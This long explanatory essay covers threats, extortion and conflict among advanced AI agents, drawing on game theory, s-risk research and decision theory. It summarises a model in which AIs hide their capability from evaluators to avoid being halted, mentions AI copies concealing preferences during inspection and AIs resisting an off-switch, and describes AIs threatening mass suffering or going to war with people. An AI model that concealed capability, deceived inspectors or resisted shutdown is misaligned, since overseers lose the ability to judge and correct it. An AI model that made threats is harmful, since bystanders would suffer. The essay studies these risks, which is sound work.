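# Threats and Extortion by Advanced AI: Could a Disposition That Causes Suffering Become Permanent?

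## What is a threat, and how could carrying one out cause vast suffering?

AI agents already buy, sell and work on behalf of people and firms, and more capable ones may come to control large sums of money, computing power or weapons. When two such agents want incompatible things, either might threaten the other to get its way. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on such conflicts, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that looks for ways to reduce suffering. It lists extortion among the failures of cooperation that could be disastrous. The worst case is when the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead. The target then suffers the harm, the threatener uses resources to inflict it and may face retaliation, and carrying out the threat does not in itself benefit anyone.

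At the extreme, carrying out a threat could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. The risk of such suffering is called a *suffering risk*, or s-risk. Human extinction is not necessarily an s-risk, since it could happen quickly and leave no one to suffer afterwards. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* places threats among the "agential" s-risks, in which an agent causes the suffering on purpose.

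*Lock-in* is a separate idea. It means a state in which a feature of the future, whether good, bad or trivial, has become very hard to change for a very long time. A readiness to make threats and carry them out could become locked in among powerful agents. They would then keep carrying out threats for as long as that readiness lasted, rather than just once.

### Threats, warnings and offers

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of threats during the Cold War. According to Schelling (1980), someone making a threat promises to do something that he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose, and the other party's behaviour decides whether it arises. A *threat*, whether made by a person or a machine, is an announcement that the speaker, or *threatener*, will harm the target unless the target meets a demand, when the speaker would otherwise have no reason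 to do so. *Extortion* is the use of a threat to get something out of the target, such as money or control of a resource. A deterrent threat has the same structure but demands that the target refrain from doing something.

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, while one who says that he will shoot is making a threat. A warning passes on true information about the speaker's incentives and can leave both sides better off. Much of ordinary competition involves warnings of this kind. As Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a firm that announces it will match any price cut by a competitor is only describing what its own interests will lead it to do. The announcement is not a threat, even if the competitor loses all its business as a result.

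Offers are harder to separate from threats, because both have the same logical form: "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which a robber might say to a victim and a drug company might say, in effect, to a patient. Threats and offers differ in how the proposal compares with what philosophers call the *baseline*, the situation the listener would have been in without it.

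The philosopher Hillel Steiner turned this comparison into a test, which the article *Coercive Offers* sets out and then criticises. Let *n* be how desirable the listener finds the course of events with no proposal at all, *a* how desirable it is to comply with the proposal, and *b* how desirable it is to refuse. Steiner's test then sorts proposals as follows:

- an offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, so refusing leaves the listener where they were;
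- a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*, so the listener would rather never have heard it;
- a mixture, or "throffer", has *a* > *n* > *b*, with a reward for complying and a penalty for refusing.

The article's objection is that an offer can be so poor that the listener prefers to turn it down, in which case *b* is greater than *a*. That seems easy enough to fix, but it is much harder to decide what *n* is.

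Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion shaped the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if compared with what usually happens, because it is an improvement, but a threat if compared with what the slave is owed, which is not to be beaten at all. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines, and explains that Nozick chose between them by asking which one the recipient would prefer. Harry Frankfurt raised another objection to the statistical baseline. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises it, a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they had come to expect, but has only made them a poorer offer.

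The moral baseline may well be the right one for judging blame or consent, but predicting how agents will treat each other requires knowing what the threatener would otherwise do. If the owner beats the slave out of cruelty and would do so whatever the slave could give in return, the proposal adds no harm. If he began the beatings so that he could demand something for stopping, the practice is extortion, even though each morning's proposal looks like an offer on its own. The same ambiguity could arise between machines. Suppose one AI system sends so many requests to another's servers that they become very slow, then proposes to stop for a fee. If it needs the answers to those requests, the fee is compensation and the deal is a trade. If it sends them only because the other might pay, the deal is extortion. The traffic looks identical in both cases, which matters in practice because some proposed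 defences require an agent to recognise threats, and Baumann grants that telling them from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult.

### Why anyone believes a threat

By definition, a threatener would rather not carry out its threat. This makes the threat hard to believe, which the strategist Daniel Ellsberg treated as the threatener's central problem in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. He modeled a threat as a small game in which the victim can comply or resist and the threatener can accept the answer or punish.

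A game in Schelling with the same structure shows why it is hard to make a threat credible. If the target resists and the threatener does not punish it, the target gets 2 and the threatener gets 1. If the threatener punishes, both get 0. If the target complies, the target gets 1 and the threatener gets more than 1. Once the target has resisted, a threatener who is free to choose will not punish, because 1 is better than 0. A target that foresees this will resist. But if the target believes the threatener will have no choice but to punish resistance, it will comply, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the threat can still work even if the punishment hurts the threatener as much as the target, or more.

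So the threatener gains by losing its freedom to back down. A *commitment* is a step that removes or penalises an agent's later options. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't do it, and the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. Ellsberg named four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit as this buyer did, leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, and being or appearing irrational.

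*Credibility* is the degree to which others have reason to believe that an agent will do what it says. Commitment usually makes an agent credible, but an agent can have one without the other. A good bluffer may be believed without having committed to anything. If an agent commits itself in secret, the commitment deters nobody, but the agent will still act on it.

With AI, commitments may become easier to make and to verify. An AI agent might change its own values or decision rule, or fix the instructions its successor will inherit, and others might be able to inspect the result. Clifton expects machine intelligence to alter agents' abilities to commit credibly, to modify themselves and to model one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the power to commit as dual-use because it makes both promises and threats believable. Ransomware, software that locks up a victim's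 data until the victim pays, works better when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data afterwards. The paper gives the example of Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system is credible because nobody can easily call it off, which also makes it dangerous if it is triggered by mistake. Agents that gain from binding themselves may also hurry to do so before their rivals, which researchers call a commitment race.

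### Making, carrying out and yielding

An agent's *threat disposition* is its settled policy on whether to make threats, whether to carry them out, and whether to yield to threats from others. These vary independently. For example, an agent might never make threats but give in to all those it receives, or it might make threats constantly but never carry them out. *Research priorities for preventing threats* therefore asks separately which kinds of AI would make threats, which could commit to carrying them out, and which would attract them.

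An *executed threat* is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not give in. If agents make *N* threats, targets refuse a share *r* of them, and threateners carry out a share *c* of the refused ones, then the number of executed threats is *N* × *r* × *c*. The three factors affect each other. Schelling observed that the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely it is to have to. In an invented example, habitual bluffers make 1,000 threats, targets refuse 90 percent of them, and the bluffers carry out 10 percent of the refused ones, which produces 90 executed threats. If the agents instead always follow through and targets refuse only 5 percent, 1,000 threats produce 50 executed ones. But agents gain more from reliable threats, so they may make more of them, and 3,000 threats would produce 150 executed ones. Making threats more credible can therefore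 increase or decrease the total harm, and the theory alone doesn't determine which.

### From a refused demand to mass suffering

Suppose two AI systems dispute control of a large block of computing capacity. One acts for a government and gives great weight to preventing suffering. The other cares only about getting the capacity. Its best leverage is to threaten whatever its opponent most wants to avoid. If that is suffering, the obvious threat is to cause some. Baumann makes the same point about AI systems that infer human preferences in order to serve them, arguing that a threatener with enough power could choose the most effective violation of those preferences.

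As in a kidnapping, a threatener can threaten to hurt anyone the target cares about, including victims who have no part in the dispute. A threat against the government's system could therefore cause suffering even if the system itself cannot suffer. The victims could be people, animals, or digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, if such minds can exist and can suffer. That question is unsettled, but it matters a great deal because software is easy to copy. A threatener with a large data centre might be able to create digital victims in order to threaten them, and in far greater numbers than any human kidnapper could capture.

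Schelling argued that, for deterrence, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. A threatener confident of success therefore has little reason to hold back. A standard counterargument is that threats can fail or be carried out by accident, so a threatener who would bear part of the damage should choose the smallest threat that works. How much this restrains a threatener depends on what it stands to lose, and a system indifferent to suffering would lose only the electricity and hardware it used to cause the suffering.

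The target may refuse the demand because it thinks the threatener is bluffing, or because it committed earlier to refusing all such demands. Schelling noted that a target that is already committed cannot be deterred, so a threatener that also commits only makes the mutual disaster certain. If the threatener has in fact given up the ability to back down, it carries out the threat, and victims who had no say in the dispute suffer on a scale that neither party wanted for its own sake.

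### Why humane values can make an agent a target

This reasoning suggests that aligning AI successfully, so that it shares or serves human values, might raise the stakes of extortion even while it lowers other risks. An agent that cares only about making paperclips cannot be moved by the prospect of someone else's pain. A threatener would have to target its paperclips, and carrying out that threat would only waste materials. An agent that cares about human values could be threatened with the outcomes people most dread, and carrying out that threat would be much worse. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, warns that executed threats could bring about the outcomes that many groups most want to avoid, and that a future in which nobody prevents threats could "end up worse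 than nothing".

An AI that is indifferent to suffering is not necessarily safer. It could harm people directly while pursuing its own goals, even without a dispute. Unlike a humane system, it would also feel no reluctance about threatening others with suffering. People would still care about suffering, so a threatener could direct its demands at them. A humane agent is most exposed to such threats when there are also powerful indifferent or malicious agents. In a conflict between two humane agents, the threats would be less believable because each agent would find them repugnant to carry out.

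Baumann notes that a threatener chooses a threat based on what it believes about the target's goals. Hiding what it cares about could therefore help a humane agent for a while, but a capable opponent might see through this. Baumann proposes giving the agent an additional, harmless goal for threats to target, known as a surrogate goal.

### Would threats really involve suffering?

One may doubt that much of this would happen, because most serious threats people have made concerned property or destruction. Ransomware gangs threaten data, unions threaten employers with lost production, and nuclear powers threaten each other with annihilation. Powerful AI systems would presumably hold resources that they need for nearly any goal, so a threat to destroy those resources would work on almost any of them, whether or not they cared about suffering. The threatener also wouldn't need to know the target's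 ethics or have the means to produce pain. Even Baumann's example of an effective violation of human preferences is killing people, which would be terrible but is not by itself an s-risk.

This is a good objection to the claim that threats of suffering would be common. Those who worry about s-risks can accept it and answer that a few such threats, carried out at sufficient scale, could outweigh all the others. But that answer depends on several assumptions. Some powerful agent has to mind the prospect of suffering more than the loss of its resources. Threateners have to be able to produce suffering on a large scale with few resources, and to convince the target that they can. Larger threats have to extract more, or extract it more reliably, despite the danger of accidents. *Research priorities for preventing threats* leaves the central points open, including what determines the size of a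 threat and whether serious threats are the most likely path to a very bad future or too improbable to lead to one. The assumption that producing suffering takes few resources seems the most sensitive to facts not yet known, since without digital minds that can suffer, there would be far fewer possible victims. The assumption hardest to reconcile with the agents' intelligence is that some of them would carry out a threat after the demand had failed, even though doing so would leave them worse off.

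## Why would capable agents carry out threats that cost everyone?

Once a target has refused a demand, carrying out the threat is a waste. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 to it, and carrying out the threat would cost it 5 and the target 100. Almost any compromise would leave both better off than an executed threat. In game theory, a *subgame perfect equilibrium* requires each agent's plan to be the best one for it at every stage the game could reach, including just after a refusal. Clifton notes in the research agenda, which the Effective Altruism Foundation also published, that rational agents who meet this standard and deal with each other only once never carry out threats.

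War poses the same puzzle on a larger scale. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) starts from a model that the political scientist James Fearon made standard. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and fighting would destroy part of it. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Whatever the odds, some split is better for both sides than war, because they can share what war would destroy.

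AI agents might be unusually good at finding settlements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which introduces a test of how language-model agents bargain, mentions economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI makes deals so easy to negotiate that self-interested parties can reach highly efficient agreements. On this view, an AI clever enough to make a terrible threat would also be able to find a settlement that makes the threat pointless.

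### Threats that pay on average

A threatener may have to choose its policy before it knows whether the target will yield. Suppose it can bind itself to carry out the threat after any refusal. If targets yield with probability *y*, its expected gain is

10*y* − 5(1 − *y*) = 15*y* − 5,

which is positive when *y* exceeds 5/(5 + 10), or one third. If 60 percent of targets yield, the threatener expects to gain 6 from those who yield and lose 2 on those who refuse, so it comes out 4 ahead. It also carries out 40 percent of its threats, for an expected harm of 40 per threat. Every execution is a loss for everyone, yet the policy makes a profit.

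That sum does not include the target's loss of 100, which matters to an indifferent threatener only because it makes targets more likely to yield. Only the threatener's own loss from carrying out a threat restrains it. If that loss fell from 5 to 1, the policy would bring a net gain whenever more than one target in eleven gave in, even if the threatener had to carry out nine threats in ten.

The model omits some possibilities, though. If the threatener could tell who would refuse, it would threaten only the 60 percent who yield, gain 6 instead of 4, and never have to carry out a threat. The two sides might also find a bargain to replace the threat. We therefore still need to explain why capable agents wouldn't learn what they need to know and make the deal.

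Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, tried to identify every reason rational agents might end up in conflict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) The agents may hold private information, be unable to commit to a settlement, make incompatible commitments, or not regard the conflict as costly. The key question for each cause is whether agents capable enough to fight would also be capable enough to remove it.

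### Private information

Suppose two AI systems dispute a block of computing capacity. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the system itself knows which. Equally matched systems have even odds of winning a fight, a strong system beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and each side loses a tenth of the block's value by fighting. A strong system that doesn't know its opponent's strength estimates its chance of winning at 65 percent, so it expects to gain 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 of the block's value from fighting. It will therefore reject an even split. If both systems are strong, no split is acceptable to both, because each would need at least 55 percent of the block.

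If the systems could prove their strength, the problem would disappear. Two strong systems would see that a fight is worth only 0.40 to each and would settle for half. A weak system facing a strong one would accept anything above 0.10. Merely announcing their strength wouldn't work, because a weak system would claim to be strong. For cases like this, Clifton's agenda draws on a theorem by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, under which a settlement can guarantee peace only if war is destructive enough. This is because the settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could be. In the example, the damage to each side would have to reach 0.15.

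Greater capability could help a great deal in preventing such threats. Clifton and colleagues point out that AIs, unlike people, could make copies of themselves and let an opponent examine the copies until it is satisfied. A target that would never yield could show this to a threatener and so avoid a pointless threat.

Disclosure is also risky, because a system that shows how it would fight may also show how to beat it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the difficulty to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that a buyer wants to check information before paying for it, but once they have checked it, they already have it for free. Similarly, an agent that learns a rival's secrets cannot credibly promise to ignore them. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) designed a way around this, in which each agent uses a device that reveals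 its private information only if the other agent's device would do the same and the other agent has committed to cooperate. They proved that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Two strong systems could then reveal their strength and split the block, each knowing that the other would not use what it had learned to attack.

The proof assumes that the devices work. In practice, an AI might hand over a doctored copy of itself, or keep a more powerful version running on another machine. A copy that realised it was being examined might hide its preferences. It is unclear whether smarter agents would improve faster at checking than at faking. Clifton and colleagues add that verification may face basic computational limits, and that adopting tools for cooperation could be risky for any AI in an early scramble between several powerful ones.

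The prospects for a bargain look worse between AIs and people. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are contesting, no bargain is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects war to yield 56 percent of the original total, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely. Scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. AIs and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein suspects that some people would put their own chance of winning at 100 percent because they have never taken seriously the idea that an AI could resist.

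Capability can be what agents have most reason to hide. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyses a game in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Let *V* be what the AI gains if people let it continue, and *η* the chance that evaluators catch it concealing its ability. As long as such AIs are not too common and each gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* to conceal its ability, all of them conceal in every equilibrium without randomised strategies. If continuing is worth 10 and evaluators catch concealment half the time, an AI will hide its ability whenever it gives up less than 5 to do so. In this game, well-aligned AIs that value continuing also hide, so people learn nothing from the evaluation about the AI's capability or intentions.

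### Promises that will not hold

Agents may agree on all the facts and still fail to settle, because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. For example, a target that hands over computing capacity makes itself weaker and the threatener stronger, so a larger demand may soon follow. A single payment that ended the matter might suit both of them. But if the threatener cannot credibly promise to stop, the target may do better to refuse, and a threatener that has committed itself to the threat will then carry it out.

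Goldstein focuses on shifts in power, which can make even a generous offer too small to prevent war. Suppose people and AIs divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would decide who gets both pots and would destroy a fifth of each. People would have a 90 percent chance of winning now, but only 10 percent later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, the AIs can insist on at least 0.72 of the second pot, because they could expect that much from a war then, which leaves people at most 0.28. Even if the AIs gave them the entire first pot, waiting would be worth at most 1.28 to people.

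Both sides would do better with a deal that gave people 80 percent of each pot than with an early war. People would get 1.6, and the AIs would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 they could expect from the war. But the AIs will have no reason to honour the deal once they are strong, and people can see this in advance. Goldstein compares this situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons. A preventive attack like this needs no demand, so it does not carry out a threat, but the same distrust can make a target refuse a demand.

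Goldstein argues that AI power could shift quickly as developers add data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AIs help to build better AIs. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because gradual change gives the two sides time to renegotiate. Some possible bargains would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, for example, while a limited right to improve itself would give it some of the strength that people feared.

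A small experiment with language models shows how fear of the other side's next move can start a fight. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking a passive opponent, second best when both held back, third best when both attacked, and worst when it was passive under attack. War broke out in 65 percent of 80 games, nearly always in the first round, and agents often justified attacking as a precaution against being attacked first. When the agents could exchange non-binding public messages, the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5 percent. When they were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

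The 65 percent figure is weak evidence of how often AIs would fight in the real world, because any attack ended the game before the victim could retaliate. The differences between versions of the game are more informative. Letting the agents talk helped, even though either could break its word.

In theory, the ability to make binding promises would remove this cause of conflict. In Mohseni's two-period model, people halt the development of more capable AI when they foresee a worse deal later, even if both sides could have reached an arrangement that was better for them than halting. If the AI can commit in the first period to a share in the second, people halt only when no arrangement would be better for both sides. Mohseni cautions that the commitment must bind an agent that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Two AIs that can read each other's code are in a better position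 to verify a commitment than people facing an AI whose workings they don't understand. Even so, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that others can exploit an agent that commits to an inflexible cooperative course, because it can't adapt when they do.

### Commitments that clash

The power to commit can also cause conflict. Suppose two AI systems, each unaware of what the other is doing, bind themselves to demand 60 percent of a resource and to fight anyone who refuses. When they meet, they will fight because both keep their word, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. In the threat model, the equivalent is a threatener that always follows through facing a target that never yields.

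Clifton and colleagues conclude that credible commitment and disclosure cannot solve this problem by themselves. Disclosure helps if it comes before the agents commit, but each may gain by committing first.

More careful commitments would reduce the danger. One idea from Clifton's agenda is for an agent to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 1. If only one commits, it takes the whole prize. If both stay flexible, they split it evenly, and if both commit, each loses 4. When the agents are in the same position and choose at random, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits one time in nine and expects to gain about 0.44. If each instead committed to fight only if the other rejected an even split, each would get 0.5, so both should prefer that commitment.

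The agents must still have the same split in mind. If each calculates that its fair share is 52% of the gains, perhaps because they use different rules for dividing them, they end up in the fight they were trying to avoid. Clifton suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it split. Smarter agents would presumably see the danger and leave themselves some room to adjust. But each would still be tempted to wait for the other to adjust, however intelligent they both are.

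Goldstein finds that a similar failure of coordination can affect how far a war spreads once it has begun. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often based that expectation on clear boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. This matters for suffering as well as for the likelihood of war, because such boundaries have kept some human conflicts from becoming much worse.

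### When an agent does not mind the conflict

So far both sides have wanted to avoid the fight. *Spite* means valuing another agent's loss for its own sake, and a small amount can greatly reduce what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. Suppose the threatener in the original model treats each unit that the target loses as worth *s* units to itself. It then loses 5 − 100*s* by carrying out the threat. If *s* is 0.03, that loss falls from 5 to 2, and a binding threat benefits the threatener on average once more than one target in six yields, instead of one in three.

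Once *s* is above 0.05, the threatener gains from the harm itself. It wants to go ahead whether or not the target gives in, so it no longer has to bind itself to follow through, and its demand is hardly a threat any more. Giving in is useless unless the spiteful agent can bind itself to stop. Unlike an indifferent threatener, it values the target's loss, so the more suffering it can cause with the same resources, the more reason it has to use them that way.

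A narrower wish to punish those who refuse would make threats credible, but the target could still avoid punishment by complying. People seem to have a similar wish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair splits, and Clifton's agenda treats this as equivalent to carrying out a threat. Clifton suggests that AIs trained alongside other agents might acquire such human-like habits, and that people who keep control of an AI's decisions could bring their own habits to those decisions.

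An agent might also prefer to fight because no compromise is of any use to it. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* chapter lists disputes over things that cannot be divided as one cause of conflict. Suppose two systems each need at least 70 percent of a data centre, and a war would give each an even chance of winning 80 percent of it. Half the data centre is worthless to both, so each would rather fight than split it evenly. But if both can bind themselves to accept the result, they could instead toss a coin for the whole data centre, which gives each the same chance of success as a war and destroys nothing.

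No such device works against spite. A spiteful agent isn't making a mistake that more intelligence would correct, and greater capability only helps it do what it wants. Clifton and colleagues therefore look to how developers train AI, particularly to avoiding training environments that favour spiteful systems.

### If threats are rare among people, why worry about AI?

Most people go years without receiving a serious threat, and most disputes between firms or governments end without anyone carrying one out. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, asks why the same shouldn't hold for AI. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, similarly argues that people who predict catastrophe have not shown that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Nation-states, for example, often have conflicting goals without inevitably destroying each other.

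Kokotajlo replies that AIs could commit themselves more easily and credibly than people, who can't simply choose to be dedicated to revenge for life. That is plausible, but it leaves the question largely open, because the same abilities would help AIs make peaceful settlements that people could never trust each other to keep.

His point about retaliation is stronger. Suppose that carrying out the threat in the original model also brought retaliation that set the threatener back by 20. It would then lose 25 in total each time it carried out a threat, so threatening would be worthwhile only if more than 71 percent of targets yielded. At 60 percent, it would lose an average of 4 per threat instead of gaining 4. People who make threats usually risk retaliation, but Kokotajlo notes that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to Svarc, point out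 that deterrence between states depends on roughly comparable power, which people would not have against a vastly superior AI. But an AI that powerful might not need threats, since it could take what it wanted. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because people do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. The lack of retaliation matters most when a threatener is out of reach but still needs something it cannot seize, such as a password or another agent's cooperation.

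People also refuse threats to protect their reputations. A child may refuse to give a bully his lunch money, even if he gets beaten for it, because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo doubts that this will protect AIs as well. A single threat could be so severe that it outweighs anything the target might lose later, and an AI may not believe that other powerful agents are waiting to exploit its weakness. However, AIs that deal with one another constantly and keep perfect records might care about their reputations more than people do. Reputation also gives threateners a reason to follow through. Clifton's agenda notes that agents who meet repeatedly can become credible by doing what they said they would, so a threatener might accept the loss of 5 today to make its next ten targets yield.

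Kokotajlo also observes that brutal threats and costly fights happen among people, especially under anarchy. Police and courts do much to keep these rare elsewhere, but they may have much less power over AIs. He does not predict disaster by default, and the human record is a fair reason to expect that most disputes between AIs will end in a settlement. It is a weaker guide to the worst cases, because people cannot rewrite their own motives and have usually had to live within reach of those they threatened.

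## Should an agent ever give in to a threat?

Whether a threatener benefits from making threats depends on how targets respond. In the earlier example, the threatener gains 10 if the target gives in. If it carries out the threat, it loses 5 and the target loses 100. A threatener that always follows through comes out ahead on average only if more than a third of targets give in, so targets as a group would do well to refuse. But if giving in means losing 10, a single target that has already been threatened must choose between losing 10 for certain and risking a loss of 100.

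### Paying because it is cheaper

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the most popular form of decision theory is *causal decision theory*. An agent that follows it weighs the possible results of each act by their probability and picks the act with the best expected result. Once a threat has arrived, nothing the agent does can change that, so it compares the loss of 10 from giving in with the expected loss from refusing, which is 100 times the chance that the threatener will follow through. It gives in whenever it puts that chance above 10 percent.

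This is sensible if the agent considers only the current choice, but it makes the agent easy to exploit. Anyone who can make a credible threat can take 10 from it and then demand more. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in and themselves give in to anyone who has arranged the incentives against them.

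*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a reputation for giving in encourages others to make threats, which gives such an agent some reason to refuse. But in the model, refusing a committed threatener leaves the target 90 worse off than giving in would, so refusing is worthwhile only if it spares the target more than nine later demands of the same size.

### Refusing so that threats do not pay

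*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should ask which answer from its decision procedure would have the best results, given that others may have predicted that answer. In one of the paper's cases, an agent called Fiona receives a blackmail letter and compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, her procedure leads her to pay, and the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. In the second, it leads her to refuse, and the blackmailer foresees this and sends no letter. The second world is better, so Fiona refuses, even though she has already received the letter.

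An *updateless agent* reaches the same answer by similar reasoning. It follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gets you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, and not paying is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays on heads, without needing to commit beforehand.

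In the threat model, whether an agent of this kind would refuse depends on how accurately threateners predict its answer. Suppose they predict correctly with probability *q*, threaten only targets they expect to yield, and carry out any threat that is refused. A target that yields then receives a threat with probability *q* and loses 10*q* on average. A target that refuses receives one only when the threatener has misjudged it, and loses 100(1 − *q*) on average. Refusing is the better policy if *q* is above 100/110, or about 91 percent. This threshold rises with the threatened harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, threateners would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time for refusing to be better.

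Defenders of refusal expect capable AIs to be very good at refusing threats. They argue that agents make threats because they expect the target to give in, so they have no reason to threaten an agent that won't. If that agent is transparent enough for others to see that it would refuse, nobody threatens it and it never suffers the consequences of refusing. They also argue that a threatener gains nothing by committing to the threat first. Mikhail Samin argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that an agent can use information when it wants to and disregard it otherwise, so when it learns of a commitment need not affect its answer.

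Samin's policy is to refuse to reward behaviour that someone adopted to influence him, so he can still give in to other unwelcome demands. He would pay rent to a landlord who evicts tenants who don't pay so that he can let the flat to someone who does, because that landlord is acting in his own interest. He would also swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, but the policy would cover the boulder if somebody had pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve.

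Schwarz finds the conclusion absurd. Suppose a blackmailer wants $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who would refuse might be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and it is too late to avoid that. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

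Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that agents like Fiona end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among agents who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Over a whole lifetime, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters, but this depends on which other agents they encounter. For example, if someone set out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory, an engineer would be unwise to build one.

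He also points out that an agent can refuse without a new decision theory. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse on ordinary causal reasoning, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. An agent could also bind itself in advance to refuse. The practical dispute is therefore more about whether refusing keeps threats away, however an agent comes to refuse, than about which theory of rationality is correct.

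### Yielding slightly too rarely

Refusing every threat makes no allowance for the possibility that the threatener is mistaken or has a different idea of what it is owed. Yudkowsky worked out a less strict policy in his story *planecrash*, and Samin extended it to threats. For example, two agents can share 100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. One thinks 50 each is fair, and the other demands 60. The first should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other then gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half.

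Under this rule, if the other side demands 90, the agent can still accept almost 5/9 of the time, because 90 × 5/9 is 50, the fair share. It then gets 10 in more than half of such cases, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused. In general, if *F* is the fair share and *D* is the demand, the agent accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*, which is the most it can accept without making the unfair demand profitable.

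In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Samin's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, a crash gives each driver −100, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can respond by swerving 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 available from the coin toss. An agent that responds this way crashes 3 percent of the time when it meets a committed driver, while an agent that never gave in would crash every time.

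The policy looks especially good in Chicken, however, because a crash hurts the committed driver so badly. When a threatener gains *g* if the target yields and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the target can yield with a probability just under *c*/(*g* + *c*) without making the threat profitable. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, that is just under one time in three. If the target loses 10 by yielding and 100 when the threat is carried out, its average loss when threatened is about 70, compared with 100 if it always refuses. If the threatener loses only 1 by carrying out the threat, the target can yield just under one time in eleven, and its average loss rises to about 92. The policy therefore improves least on always refusing when the threatener has little to lose, as an AI indifferent to suffering might.

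The target also has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. A threatener has reason to exaggerate how much it could lose, because a target can safely yield more often when the threatener has more to lose. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. An agent with partial knowledge can yield with a probability low enough to be safe on any plausible estimate of those payoffs, but the wider the uncertainty, the closer that probability gets to zero.

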